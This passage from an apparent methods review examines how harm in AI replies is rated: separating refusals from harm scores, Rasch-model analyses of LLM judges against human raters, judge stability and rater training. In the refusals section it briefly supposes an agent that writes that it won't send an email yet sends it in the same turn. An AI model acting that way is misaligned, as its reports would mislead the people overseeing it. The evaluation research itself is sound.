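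Splitting a level is therefore most justified when it relies on questions whose answers raters can check, such as Owiredu-Ashley's questions about whether an agent's action was reversible or reached anyone else. No study appears to have compared the two methods on the same harmful replies.

*Autorubric* also lets the judge answer that it can't assess a criterion. A judge could use this option when a reply discusses "your tablets" without establishing which tablets the user takes. The framework can leave such criteria out of the score, but a harm team that did this might drop some of its most dangerous cases. It would be safer to have a person review the cases the judge can't assess.

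### Refusals and harmless replies

Most harm scales put refusals at the bottom. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a comparison of methods for judging harmfulness, quotes a judge prompt that gives both refusals and irrelevant replies the lowest of ten ratings. Ford and colleagues also put refusals at level 1, but had annotators flag complete refusals. The Claude models had the highest refusal rates in both generations, which helped keep their harm ratings low. Ford and colleagues conclude that harm scores do not distinguish declining to answer from answering harmlessly, and that evaluators should treat refusal as a separate outcome.

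Suppose two models each receive 100 dangerous prompts, and each gives ten harmful replies. Model A refuses 80 of the prompts and model B refuses ten. Both have a harm rate of 10%, but 50% of model A's non-refusals were harmful, compared with 11% of model B's. If a later version of model A refused less often, its harm rate could rise sharply.

Giving refusals their own level would not solve this, because the levels are ordered by harm, and refusals have no fixed place in that order. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon does no harm, but refusing to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance might. A reply can also open with a refusal and then give dangerous instructions anyway.

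A separate question avoids these problems, and raters may find it easy to answer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, two annotators independently sorted 100 replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and agreed on every one. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, has a harm score from 1 to 5 and a separate yes-or-no label for written refusals. Separating them is especially useful for agents because an agent could write that it won't send an email and still send it in the same turn.

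Harmless replies need their own level at the bottom of the scale, since most replies belong there and the harm rate depends on where that level ends. A harmless refusal can go in this level too, as long as the rater records the refusal separately.

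## Do LLM judges use the levels as people do?

Suppose a person puts a reply at level 3 and an LLM judge puts it at level 4. The judge may be stricter about everything, it may read this question more broadly, or it may move from level 3 to level 4 after a smaller increase in harm than the person does. An agreement statistic such as alpha combines these differences into one number, while the many-facet Rasch model estimates them separately. John Linacre developed the model in the late 1980s from Georg Rasch's earlier work on tests.

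### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose a level rather than the level just below it:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = H - D - R - T_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that a particular rater gives an item level $k$ on one question. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A value of 0 means that the two levels are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of the higher level by about 2.7. The terms on the right are:

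- $H$, the item's harm. Raters give higher levels to more harmful items.
- $D$, the question's difficulty. Many hateful comments are insulting but few call for genocide, so a question about genocide has a higher difficulty than one about insults.
- $R$, the rater's term. The model subtracts it, so a rater with a high value gives high levels less readily.
- $T_k$, the threshold between level $k$ and the level below. When the other three terms add up to exactly this value, the rater is equally likely to choose either level.

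In this invented example, two raters score the blood-pressure reply on a three-level question. The reply's harm is 1.5, the question's difficulty is 0.5, and the thresholds are −1 (between levels 1 and 2) and 1 (between levels 2 and 3). Rater A's term is −1 and rater B's is 1.

For rater A, the log-odds of level 2 over level 1 are 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3, which makes level 2 about 20.1 times as likely as level 1. The log-odds of level 3 over level 2 are 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1, which makes level 3 about 2.7 times as likely as level 2, and therefore about 54.6 times as likely as level 1. Dividing 1, 20.1 and 54.6 by their sum gives the three probabilities.

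| | Rater A | Rater B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater's term | −1 | 1 |
| Log-odds of level 2 over level 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Log-odds of level 3 over level 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability of level 1 | 1% | 21% |
| Probability of level 2 | 27% | 58% |
| Probability of level 3 | 72% | 21% |

Rasch researchers call the rater's term "severity", so they would call B the more "severe" rater, even though B is the lenient one on a harm scale and A is the strict one.

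The model can separate raters' strictness from items' harmfulness only if the raters rate some of the same items. The two groups of annotators in the study by Ford and colleagues apparently had no items in common.

### A dataset built for the model

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, planned their data collection around this requirement. They gathered 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and recruited 11,143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated 26 comments, including six from a small reference set that the researchers picked to illustrate different degrees of hatefulness. The other 20 came from the main collection, where each comment went to four people. These shared comments linked all the raters in one network.

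The result is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Its raters answered ten questions about each comment, covering sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior or superior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends a group, and whether it is hate speech. The hate speech question had three possible answers (yes, no and unclear), and the others had five, often running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

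Kennedy and colleagues theorised eight levels of speech, from support for a group, through neutral speech, to calls for genocide. Their estimated comment scores had a reliability of 94%, which they interpret as enough to separate five or six levels. The first version of the paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), gives the estimated score of one example comment for each level. The examples for violence and genocide scored 2.55 and 2.69, a gap of 0.14, while the neutral and bias examples scored −0.50 and 0.90, a gap ten times as large. One comment per level can't establish how the levels are spaced, but these scores illustrate why it is risky to treat every step as equal.

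The scores didn't always follow the theorised order either. The paper's first version placed counterspeech, which opposes hate speech, furthest from genocide, with supportive speech next to it. But its supportive example scored −2.99, further from genocide than its counterspeech example at −0.82. The later version reverses these two levels.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters with different terms in the model should give different answers to the same comment, so disagreement is not a defect if each rater applies a consistent standard. The model can estimate each rater's standard and remove its effect from the comment's score. In the first version of their paper, they argue that this adjustment replaces agreement as a check on quality.

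That goes too far for harm ratings, because the adjustment removes only differences between raters and leaves any bias they share. It also assumes that a rater is about equally strict on every question and every kind of comment, which is fairly often untrue of language models.

### Nine language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol gave the corpus's questions to four closed models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and five with downloadable weights (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5). The models rated 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, and a larger set of 5,990 comments. Every comment in the larger set had at least four human raters, at least 75% of whom agreed on which group it targeted.

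Sachdeva and Boudol then fixed the measurement scale in three ways:

- On the human-only scale, people's ratings determine every term.
- On the LLM-only scale, the nine models' ratings determine every term.
- On the human-anchored scale, comments and questions keep the values that people's ratings gave them. The models' ratings determine only the models' own terms and the thresholds.

The human-only and LLM-only scales put comments in much the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. This is enough to find the most hateful comments, but not to apply a fixed release threshold. The larger set excluded comments whose target is unclear, and the correlation may be lower for those.

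The two scales differed more in the distances between questions than in the order of comments. The questions about respect, insult and attack had similar spacing on both, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM-only scale. The models gave high answers to these questions only when comments were more extreme.

On the human-anchored scale, all nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. The rater's term was closest to zero for GPT-5.4, at −0.18, and furthest for Llama, at −1.27, so Llama has about three times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent answers. Sachdeva and Boudol also tested 33 models on the reference comments and found that models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to flag less readily (r = 0.52). More capable models released since then may therefore be closer to the median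 person, or even more lenient than that person, but a correlation of this size allows many exceptions.

#### Stricter on one question, more lenient on another

A single term for each model doesn't show how its ratings vary by question. Sachdeva and Boudol added an adjustment for every combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models were more willing to call a comment hate speech than their overall terms predicted, but most were more reluctant than predicted on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

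Two of the comments with the largest disagreements show how this can happen. One swears at an immigrant and demands that they learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models. The other describes violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, while only one model did.

Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs read the most serious questions more literally than people do. They also suspect that safety training makes LLMs apply the hate speech label to almost any negative language near the name of a group. The literal reading may be better for the genocide question, since a comment can describe violence without calling for "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", which is what the question is about. The corpus has no expert reference ratings, so the analysis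 can show that people and LLMs differ but not which are right.

This pattern matters when correcting a strict judge. Suppose a judge's overall term is −0.5, with adjustments of −0.6 on the hate speech question and 0.8 on the genocide question. Its effective terms are then −1.1 and 0.3, so compared with a rater at zero, it's much stricter on the hate speech label and slightly more lenient on genocide. Correcting only for the overall term would leave the judge too strict on the label and make it even more lenient on genocide.

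A harm scale could have the same problem if its levels describe different things, as they often do. A judge might readily raise a reply from level 1 to level 2 because the reply mentions drugs, but be less likely to choose level 5 because that level's anchor refers to a likely death and the reply doesn't mention one. No study in this group tested whether this happens.

#### Agreement between models and agreement with people

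Sachdeva and Boudol also report ordinary agreement statistics for the reference comments. The last column below gives the average quadratic weighted kappa between each model's answers and the median human answer.

| Question | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Mean kappa, model and median person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respect | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.920 |
| Hate speech | 0.662 | 0.861 | 0.700 |
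| Violence | 0.697 | 0.758 | 0.872 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.553 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Genocide | 0.640 | 0.547 | 0.791 |

On every question except genocide, the models agreed with one another more than people did with each other. On the hate speech label, the models' alpha was the second highest of the ten questions, but their kappa with people was the lowest. A team that checked only whether its judges agreed with one another would have counted the hate speech label among its best questions.

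### Thresholds in the wrong order

The thresholds between levels should rise. If "strongly agree" expresses more than "agree", it should take a more hateful comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models' thresholds rose in order on sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. Insult and status each had one threshold out of order, and the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no consistent order.

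In the invented three-level question, for example, swapping the thresholds makes the lower one 1 and the upper one −1. When the other terms add up to zero, the probabilities of levels 1, 2 and 3 are then 42%, 16% and 42%. Level 3 becomes the most likely choice if the reply is more harmful, and level 1 if it is less harmful, so level 2 is never the most likely choice.

Thresholds may be out of order just because raters have little use for a level, even if they understand it. For example, a comment either calls for violence or doesn't, so a rater who has decided that it does may go straight to "strongly agree".

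This also explains how alpha on violence could be 0.758 despite the problem. If all nine models answered "strongly agree" for the same violent comments and "strongly disagree" for all the others, their alpha would be 1, even though they never used the three answers in between. The actual alpha also comes from the 70 reference comments and the thresholds from the 5,990 others, so the two results don't conflict.

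#### Merging levels

The usual repair is to merge a level that isn't working with one of its neighbours and fit the model again. The researchers behind the corpus had already done this with people's ratings, as Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*:

| Questions | Original number of answers | Number after merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, respect | 5 | 5 |
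| Insult, attack or defence | 5 | 4 |
| Humiliation | 5 | 3 |
| Status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide | 5 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 3 | 2 |

So people also had trouble with five answers to the gravest questions, and the models differ from people less there than their disordered thresholds first suggest. On humiliation, the models may even have used the answers better than people did, since the models' thresholds were in order, whereas the researchers had merged people's five answers into three.

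Merging levels raised alpha among people on all ten questions, especially status, dehumanisation and violence. Sachdeva and colleagues chose the mergers to improve the fit of the Rasch model, so the rise in alpha is some independent evidence that the discarded distinctions were mostly noise. They had also excluded raters for reasons such as rushing, erratic answers and extreme strictness, leaving 8,472 of 11,143. Dropping extreme raters makes the remaining ones look more alike, so a harm team should report how many raters it removed and why.

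Merging levels loses information, and how much that matters depends on the decisions that use the scale. If levels 4 and 5 both send a reply to urgent review, merging them doesn't change which replies are sent there. If only level 5 does, merging removes a boundary the team relies on, so rewriting the two anchors and collecting new ratings would be better. Even when merging looks safe, raters may behave differently with fewer levels, so the team should test the shorter scale on new replies before adopting it.

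### Question order and target group

A judge's term can also depend on the order of the questions in the prompt. The original prompt began with sentiment and asked about genocide near the end. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the first eight questions, so that genocide came first, and had the models rate the reference comments again. Most models then flagged less readily, but the change was significant only for the four that scored lowest on the capability index: Llama, GPT-OSS, Grok and MiniMax.

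Among these models, the odds changed by a factor of between 1.31 (MiniMax) and 1.84 (GPT-OSS). If a model deciding between "agree" and "strongly agree" were equally likely to choose either, its chance of choosing "strongly agree" with the questions reversed would fall from 50% to 43% at a factor of 1.31 and to 35% at a factor of 1.84. Order may not be the only cause, because the reversed prompt also left out an example that the original used to explain dehumanisation, but that affected only one of the ten questions.

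Asking each question in a separate prompt, which Sunkavalli found to reduce halo in essay scoring, changed most models' terms only slightly. The main exception was MiniMax, whose term fell from −0.40 to −1.03, nearly doubling its odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent answers. A harm team should therefore treat a change in question order or a switch to separate prompts as a new version of the rubric, and re-rate a common set of replies before comparing new results with old.

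How readily the models flagged a comment also depended on the group it targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated an adjustment for each pairing of the nine models with the 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, even at a lenient 10% significance level. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall terms predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models were generally more reluctant to flag comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to flag less readily than predicted, and the less capable ones more readily.

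With thousands of comments, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the number of significant adjustments shows how common these effects are, not how large. The adjustments also measure departures from people's ratings, which have group effects of their own. Sachdeva and colleagues cite earlier work on the same corpus in which people were more likely to find hateful elements in comments about groups they belonged to. More than 80% of the raters were White and 42% were Christian. If these raters missed some hostility towards Muslims, the models' greater tendency to flag it might make the models' ratings more accurate.

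For harm ratings, the equivalent test would compare a judge with people separately for each kind of reply, such as medical advice, financial advice and instructions for crimes. A judge could match people on average while being too strict about crime and too lenient about medicine, which would make a medical chatbot look safer than it is.

Sachdeva and Boudol studied comments that people had written on social media, mostly in English, so their results may not hold for AI output or other languages. They collected only one rating per comment from each model under each condition. They argue that with so many comments, repeated ratings would be unlikely to increase the standard errors much, but a single rating of a single reply could still be atypical. Some of the 33 models declined to rate certain comments. Claude Sonnet 4 refused eight of the 70 reference comments. If a harm judge refuses the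 worst replies most often, its average rating will be misleadingly low.

### Ratings of AI output

*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared human and LLM ratings of model-written text. Seventeen pairs of graduate students gave the same prompts to three small models, Mistral 7B, MPT 7B and StableLM 7B, and rated the harmfulness of the replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then rated the replies to 984 of these prompts by the same criteria.

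The students gave 0 to a harmless reply and ranked the harmful ones from 1 to 3, so a 1 could mean the least harmful of three bad replies or the only harmful reply of the three. Because the numbers had no fixed meaning, Atil and colleagues could not use alpha or an ordinary correlation. They used rank-biased overlap, which compares the first place in two rankings, then the first two places, and so on, and runs from 0 to 1.

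The judges overlapped less with the students (0.53 to 0.60) than with one another (0.70 to 0.79). These figures include no correction for chance, and even random rankings of three replies will overlap, so the difference between the two ranges is more informative than either alone. On a subset of 85 prompts, two experts overlapped more with the students (0.66) than with any of the judges (0.44 to 0.57). The judges evidently shared tendencies that neither the students nor the experts had.

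The judges also found less harm than the students did, the opposite of what Sachdeva and Boudol found. The closest match was for MPT's replies, of which students called 61% harmful and Claude 56%. The reason for the reversal is hard to identify because the two studies differ in many ways. Atil and colleagues used older models as judges, AI-written replies and a broader list of harms that included leaks of personal information. The reversal is a good reason not to assume that LLM judges are generally strict or lenient. Each judge needs to be compared with people on the rubric and kind of text it will rate.

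Correcting for strictness would not have fixed every disagreement. When one prompt asked how to rob someone, Llama gave its highest rating to a reply that only described the setting for a robbery, while the other raters reserved theirs for a reply with more practical details, such as how to approach the victim. Subtracting the same amount from all of Llama's ratings would not change this mistaken order.

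Judges may do better when they only have to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on eight sets of examples, including harmful behaviour, illegal activity and malicious code. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters closely matched the human labels. But one person supplied all the labels, so the study can't show whether a second person would have matched them any better than the models did. It also had no intermediate levels, so it doesn't test whether judges would misuse them. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked some of the material to be judged.

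### Stable judges that disagree with people

Having a judge repeat its ratings is an easy test, but it can't detect any of these differences. The two small models that Tiwari tested as judges of chatbot quality nearly always repeated their own scores. Yet on a scale of 0 to 100, LLaMA scored replies an average of 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen 9.5 points higher. The two models' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either model's did with people's.

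Subtracting 23 points from LLaMA's scores would remove the average gap but not the disagreement about which replies were better. That disagreement depended heavily on the task. LLaMA's correlation with people was 0.592 for factual questions but only 0.026 for mathematics. A harm judge could likewise be dependable on threats but useless on drug doses, even though its scores would look stable on both.

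Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a harder test of stability. They made small changes to the judge's prompt, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, and fitted a graded response model to the scores:

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta_j - b_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of item $j$, and $b_{pk}$ is the threshold for a score of at least $k$ under version $p$ of the prompt. The term $a_p$, which the Rasch model lacks, measures how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality under that version. This term makes the model more flexible, but the model also forces the thresholds into rising order, so it cannot reveal out-of-order thresholds like those Sachdeva and Boudol found on the most serious questions.

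Choi and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none met their standards for stability and reliability on every criterion. For summaries, GPT-4o was stable on three of four criteria but not on coherence. More detailed instructions generally helped. Asking judges to reason before scoring often helped further, but it made GPT-4o-mini less stable on all five criteria for dialogue. Moving from three levels to five raised reliability on the three dialogue criteria where the researchers tried it, but moving to seven brought no consistent further gain. They studied the quality of text and images rather than harm, and the judges are well behind current models.

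Choi and colleagues' comparison of LLM judges with people can help tell whether a judge needs rescaling or replacing. For each human score, they calculated the median quality implied by the judge's ratings. When judges rated the coherence of summaries, this median rose with the human score for every judge, but at different rates. The researchers call this a calibration mismatch, which rescaling might partly correct. For the visual quality of edited images, the median sometimes stayed flat or fell as the human score rose, so the judges may have been measuring something different from what people were measuring.

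A harm team could draw the same graph using reference ratings from level 1 to level 5. If the judge's ratings rise steadily but too slowly, the team can convert them to the reference scale. If they stay flat between levels 3 and 4, the judge isn't separating those levels, and no conversion can recover the difference.

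## Does training raters help, and what is its counterpart for an LLM judge?

When a human rater can't separate level 3 from level 4, a team can try to teach the difference. Psychologists have compared two main ways of training people who rate job performance. Rater error training warns raters against common mistakes, such as leniency and halo. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what belongs at each level. It has done better on tests of accuracy, although practice and feedback may account for much of its benefit.

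### Warning raters about errors

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, gives the full script of an error-training session for students. To mislead the students, the trainer introduces a videotaped manager as "a very good interviewer" before they rate the manager on five dimensions. Experts had rated this manager 3.3 on one dimension and 6.1 on another, on a seven-level scale, so students who give high ratings throughout have probably relied on the introduction. The trainer explains that this is halo. After a second videotape, they discuss other errors, such as comparing one manager with the last and being too generous to everyone.

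The session doesn't teach students what a good interview looks like. Someone who learns that their ratings may be too high still doesn't know which ones to lower, or by how much. Pulakos cites Landy and Farr's suggestion that such training merely gives raters a new habit, such as spreading out their scores. In the 1979 study of two jobs, Borman had found that training reduced halo, though unevenly, and did not improve accuracy.

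### Teaching a shared standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative. A typical session goes like this:

1. The trainer explains that the job has several dimensions and that raters should score each one separately.
2. Trainees receive the rating scale, and the trainer goes through the definitions and anchors.
3. The trainer describes further examples of behaviour and explains why one deserves a 7, say, and another a 5.
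4. Trainees watch a practice performance and rate it on their own.
5. The trainer writes everyone's ratings on a board, and the group discusses what led to each one.
6. The trainer gives the reference rating for each dimension and explains it.

Some versions repeat the last three steps with another performance.

Trainee harm raters might practise on the reply about blood-pressure tablets and split between levels 2 and 4. The trainer would then explain that the reference rating is 4 because the rubric requires raters to assume the user follows the reply. All the trainees could apply that rule to the next reply, whereas from a warning about leniency they would learn only that someone's rating might be too low.

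Pulakos compared the two approaches by randomly assigning 108 students to error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, a mixture of the two, or no training. In this early form, the trainer used the reference ratings to guide the discussion but didn't read them out. Each programme lasted about 90 minutes, and the students then rated six more managers.

| Training | Mean distance from reference (levels) | Correlation with reference | Average rating minus reference | Excess halo |
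| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | +0.27 | 0.50 |
| Error | 1.22 | 0.77 | +0.38 | 0.05 |
| Frame-of-reference | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | −0.03 | 0.11 |

The correlations are converted from the transformed averages that Pulakos reports. Excess halo is how far the correlations between a rater's ratings on different dimensions exceed those in the reference ratings, measured on a similar transformed scale.

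Error training almost eliminated the excess halo, but the ratings were not significantly closer to the reference than those of untrained students. Frame-of-reference training left most of the halo but produced the ratings closest to the reference. It was also the only kind of training that reduced leniency, which in appraisal means ratings that are too high. Students warned about leniency were slightly more lenient than untrained students, though the difference was not significant.

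Error training did raise the correlation with the reference ratings. That might help a harm team that only wants to rank replies, but not one with a release threshold.

Adding error training to frame-of-reference training lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.77. Several students who received both told Pulakos that they had deliberately spread out their ratings to "avoid the errors", although they would have preferred to rate some managers more evenly. But the combined training also fitted twice as much information into the same 90 minutes, which may instead explain the lower correlation.

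In a later study, *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) trained 85 students and 42 employees. Those who received error training knew more about rating biases afterwards. Those who received a combination of four kinds of training, including error and frame-of-reference training, came closest to the experts' ratings of an employee's main tasks. Warnings about errors therefore don't always make ratings worse, though we can't tell from this study whether they added anything to the combined programme.

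#### Training depends on the anchors

In Pulakos's experiment, frame-of-reference training improved accuracy on only three of the five dimensions. It helped with "developing the subordinate", where the top level included setting up a specific development programme, but not with "establishing and maintaining rapport", where the top level included discussing problems in a warm and supportive way. Pulakos suggests that the successful dimensions had clearer behavioural cues. If so, a trainer will struggle to teach harm raters a level whose only anchor is the word "serious".

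Clear anchors alone may not make ratings consistent. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who handle search dogs, concluded that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters. It recommends that raters also discuss examples of different levels.

### How large is the benefit?

Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four training strategies: error training, frame-of-reference training, training in the dimensions of performance, and training in how to observe behaviour. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report its estimate that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters.

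*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) analysed more than four times as many studies and produced a lower estimate of 0.50. At that effect size, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters. The two meta-analyses also measured accuracy differently, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that training had become less effective. The later figure is a safer guide to what a team should expect because it rests on much more evidence.

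Roch and colleagues found that training most improved Borman's differential accuracy and behavioural accuracy, which concerns how well raters remember what they saw. Borman's measure ignores constant gaps between a rater's scores and the reference ratings, so a harm team shouldn't assume that training has also corrected its raters' overall level. Training did correct it in Pulakos's experiment and in the one by Hoffman and colleagues, but the team still needs to compare raters' levels with the reference ratings directly.

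The gains may come from changing how raters think about the job. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* found that trained raters had a mental picture of performance closer to a reference standard than untrained raters did, and that people with a closer picture rated more accurately. This also means training will teach a mistaken standard as effectively as a good one.

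Much of this evidence comes from students who rated videotapes shortly after training, and evidence from working professionals is thinner. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review of training for medical examiners, found seven studies of general training programmes, most of which barely evaluated the training or only asked participants what they thought of it. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 44 surgeons to a longer or shorter frame-of-reference session, with no untrained group. Their accuracy against an expert consensus was 88% and 80% respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference.

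For harm raters, who also rate a reply soon after reading it, the laboratory may be the better model.

### Matching the training to the scale

The best training also depends on what raters have to do with the scale. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, randomly assigned 144 students to six groups. Half used a behaviourally anchored scale with seven levels. The others used an observation scale, reporting how many times each manager did certain things, from 0 to "3+".

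Students using each scale received frame-of-reference training, observation training or, as a control, a role-play exercise. Frame-of-reference training taught students how effective different behaviours were. Observation training had them memorise the behaviours on each dimension and keep a mental tally, without judging whether each behaviour was good or bad.

| Scale | Matched training | Mismatched training | No rater training |
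| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviourally anchored | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Observation | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The figures are mean distances from the reference ratings, so lower is better. One row is in levels and the other in counts, so the two rows can't be compared.

Observation training helped somewhat on the anchored scale, perhaps because students who remembered what a manager did could match it to an anchor. Frame-of-reference training made almost no difference on the observation scale. Pulakos suggests students given this training formed an overall judgement of each manager, which was little help when they had to report how often something happened.

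Agreement followed a similar pattern, with a mean intraclass correlation on the anchored scale of 0.70 after matched training, 0.62 after mismatched training and 0.50 after none. But with only 24 students in each group, only one of the differences on individual dimensions was statistically significant.

Observation training may have helped partly because it closely resembled the test. Students memorised the behaviours they would later count, and Pulakos had adjusted the wording of these items to match what the managers did on the tapes. Similarly, harm raters who learn a checklist of known dangers might accurately rate replies that contain those dangers but miss a new kind of harm.

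Even with matched training, students using the anchored scale missed the reference rating by an average of 0.89 levels, or about 15% of the scale's range. An equivalent error on a five-level scale would be 0.6 of a level. Harm raters with errors this large would still put many borderline replies on the wrong side of a release threshold.

Harm raters should be trained on the judgement they will make. Raters who choose one overall level for a reply need to see why examples belong at different levels. Raters who use Owiredu-Ashley's scale for agents need practice in finding the worst action in a long log, because someone who knows every level can still overlook the email that determines the rating. This advice is an inference, since Pulakos tested neither task.

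### Practice and feedback

A frame-of-reference session combines explanation, practice and feedback, and any of them could be responsible for the improvement. The control groups in Pulakos's experiments made no practice ratings, so comparisons with them can't separate these effects. Students in error training practised on the same two videotapes as those in frame-of-reference training, but their ratings were further from the reference, so practice alone can't explain the advantage of frame-of-reference training.

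A 2017 experiment, *Rater training*, tried to isolate the effect of each part of the training and used a more demanding control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Instruction aimed at accuracy increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

Two other experiments, one with 58 students and one with 45 people from the workforce, controlled for practice in another way, by having participants rate performances twice before training and once afterwards. Frame-of-reference training improved their ratings beyond what they gained from repeating the task. This doesn't conflict with the 2017 result if feedback caused the further improvement.

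A harm team that measures only agreement after training could therefore conclude that a lecture on the rubric worked when it had not. It would be better to keep the lecture short and have trainees spend most of the session rating real replies, with the trainer explaining the reference rating after each one. Teams should also test trainees on new replies, because they may remember the answers from the session.

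### Does training help most with the worst cases?

One analysis pooled 471 students from four experiments, including the one by Hoffman and colleagues. Of the students, 302 received frame-of-reference training and 169 received a general introduction to performance appraisal. All rated two videotaped managers, one below average and one above.

The difference in performance between the two managers accounted for 54.6% of the variance in trained students' ratings and 33.5% in untrained students' ratings. Disagreement about the size of that difference accounted for 13.0% of the variance among trained students and 22.8% among untrained students. Almost all the improvement was in ratings of the weaker manager, whom untrained students rated too generously on five of six measures. Both groups rated the stronger manager similarly.

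The researchers suggest giving trainees more examples of poor performance. For harm rating, the equivalent would be more examples of harmful replies, because untrained raters may recognise a harmless reply easily but underestimate a dangerous one. This is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. The study had only one weak manager and one strong one, so another difference between them, such as appearance, could have caused the result. The weak manager was not terrible, with reference ratings of 2.7 on four dimensions and 3.5 on the fifth, on a scale from 1 to 5. Also, only the trained students had a practice videotape.

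The theory seems most plausible for harms that require knowledge to recognise. An untrained rater can see that a death threat is dangerous but may not know that stopping certain tablets suddenly can cause a stroke. Training should still include plenty of replies near the bottom of the scale, since raters in Ford and colleagues' study disagreed most often over levels 1 and 2. If nearly every practice reply is harmful, trainees might also expect harm and rate ordinary replies too high.

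### What can take the place of training for an LLM judge?

Most parts of a frame-of-reference session have a rough equivalent for an LLM judge.

| Part of the session | Equivalent for an LLM judge |
| --- | --- |
| Explaining the scale | The rubric in the prompt |
| Discussing examples of each level | Rated examples in the prompt |
| Practice with feedback | Comparing the judge's ratings with reference ratings, then revising the prompt or fine-tuning the model |

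The last row omits a large difference between people and LLM judges. People remember a practice session, but an ordinary LLM judge starts each new prompt with the same weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour), so rating 100 practice replies in separate prompts teaches it nothing. The designer can instead study its mistakes and edit the prompt, or fine-tune the model, which changes the weights through further training on labelled examples.

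For an LLM judge, the equivalent of error training is an instruction about which score to favor when unsure. The StrongReject judge prompt, reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval*, has the judge rate how convincing and specific a reply is and choose 5 if it can't decide between 4 and 5. This rule may suit a team that prefers false alarms to missed harmful replies, but it doesn't define the difference between a 4 and a 5.

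#### Rated examples in the prompt

Examples can show a judge where a level begins, but they don't help every judge. In the study by Huynh and colleagues, adding examples and context to the rubric helped GPT-4o but not Llama 3.1 70B.

Examples might also bias a judge, as untypical anchors biased people in the experiment by Murphy and Constans. If all the level 4 examples in its prompt gave dangerous medical advice, for instance, the judge might rate other medical replies too high or financial ones too low. A designer can test for this by swapping in different examples with the same reference ratings and having the judge rate the same replies again. If many ratings change, the judge is responding to incidental features of the examples.

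#### Revising the prompt

*HarmMetric Eval* tested a revised prompt and fine-tuning. It counted a reply as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. For each harmful request, it included four harmful replies and eight harmless ones. Three of the harmless replies were safe, such as refusals, and three were about something else. One only repeated the request, and one was an empty promise, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it.

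For each request, a judge scores 0 unless it rates every harmful reply above every safe one. A judge that does so scores 1 if its lowest-rated harmful reply is rated above the highest-rated of the other five harmless replies, 0.75 if the two tie, and 0.5 if the harmful reply is rated lower.

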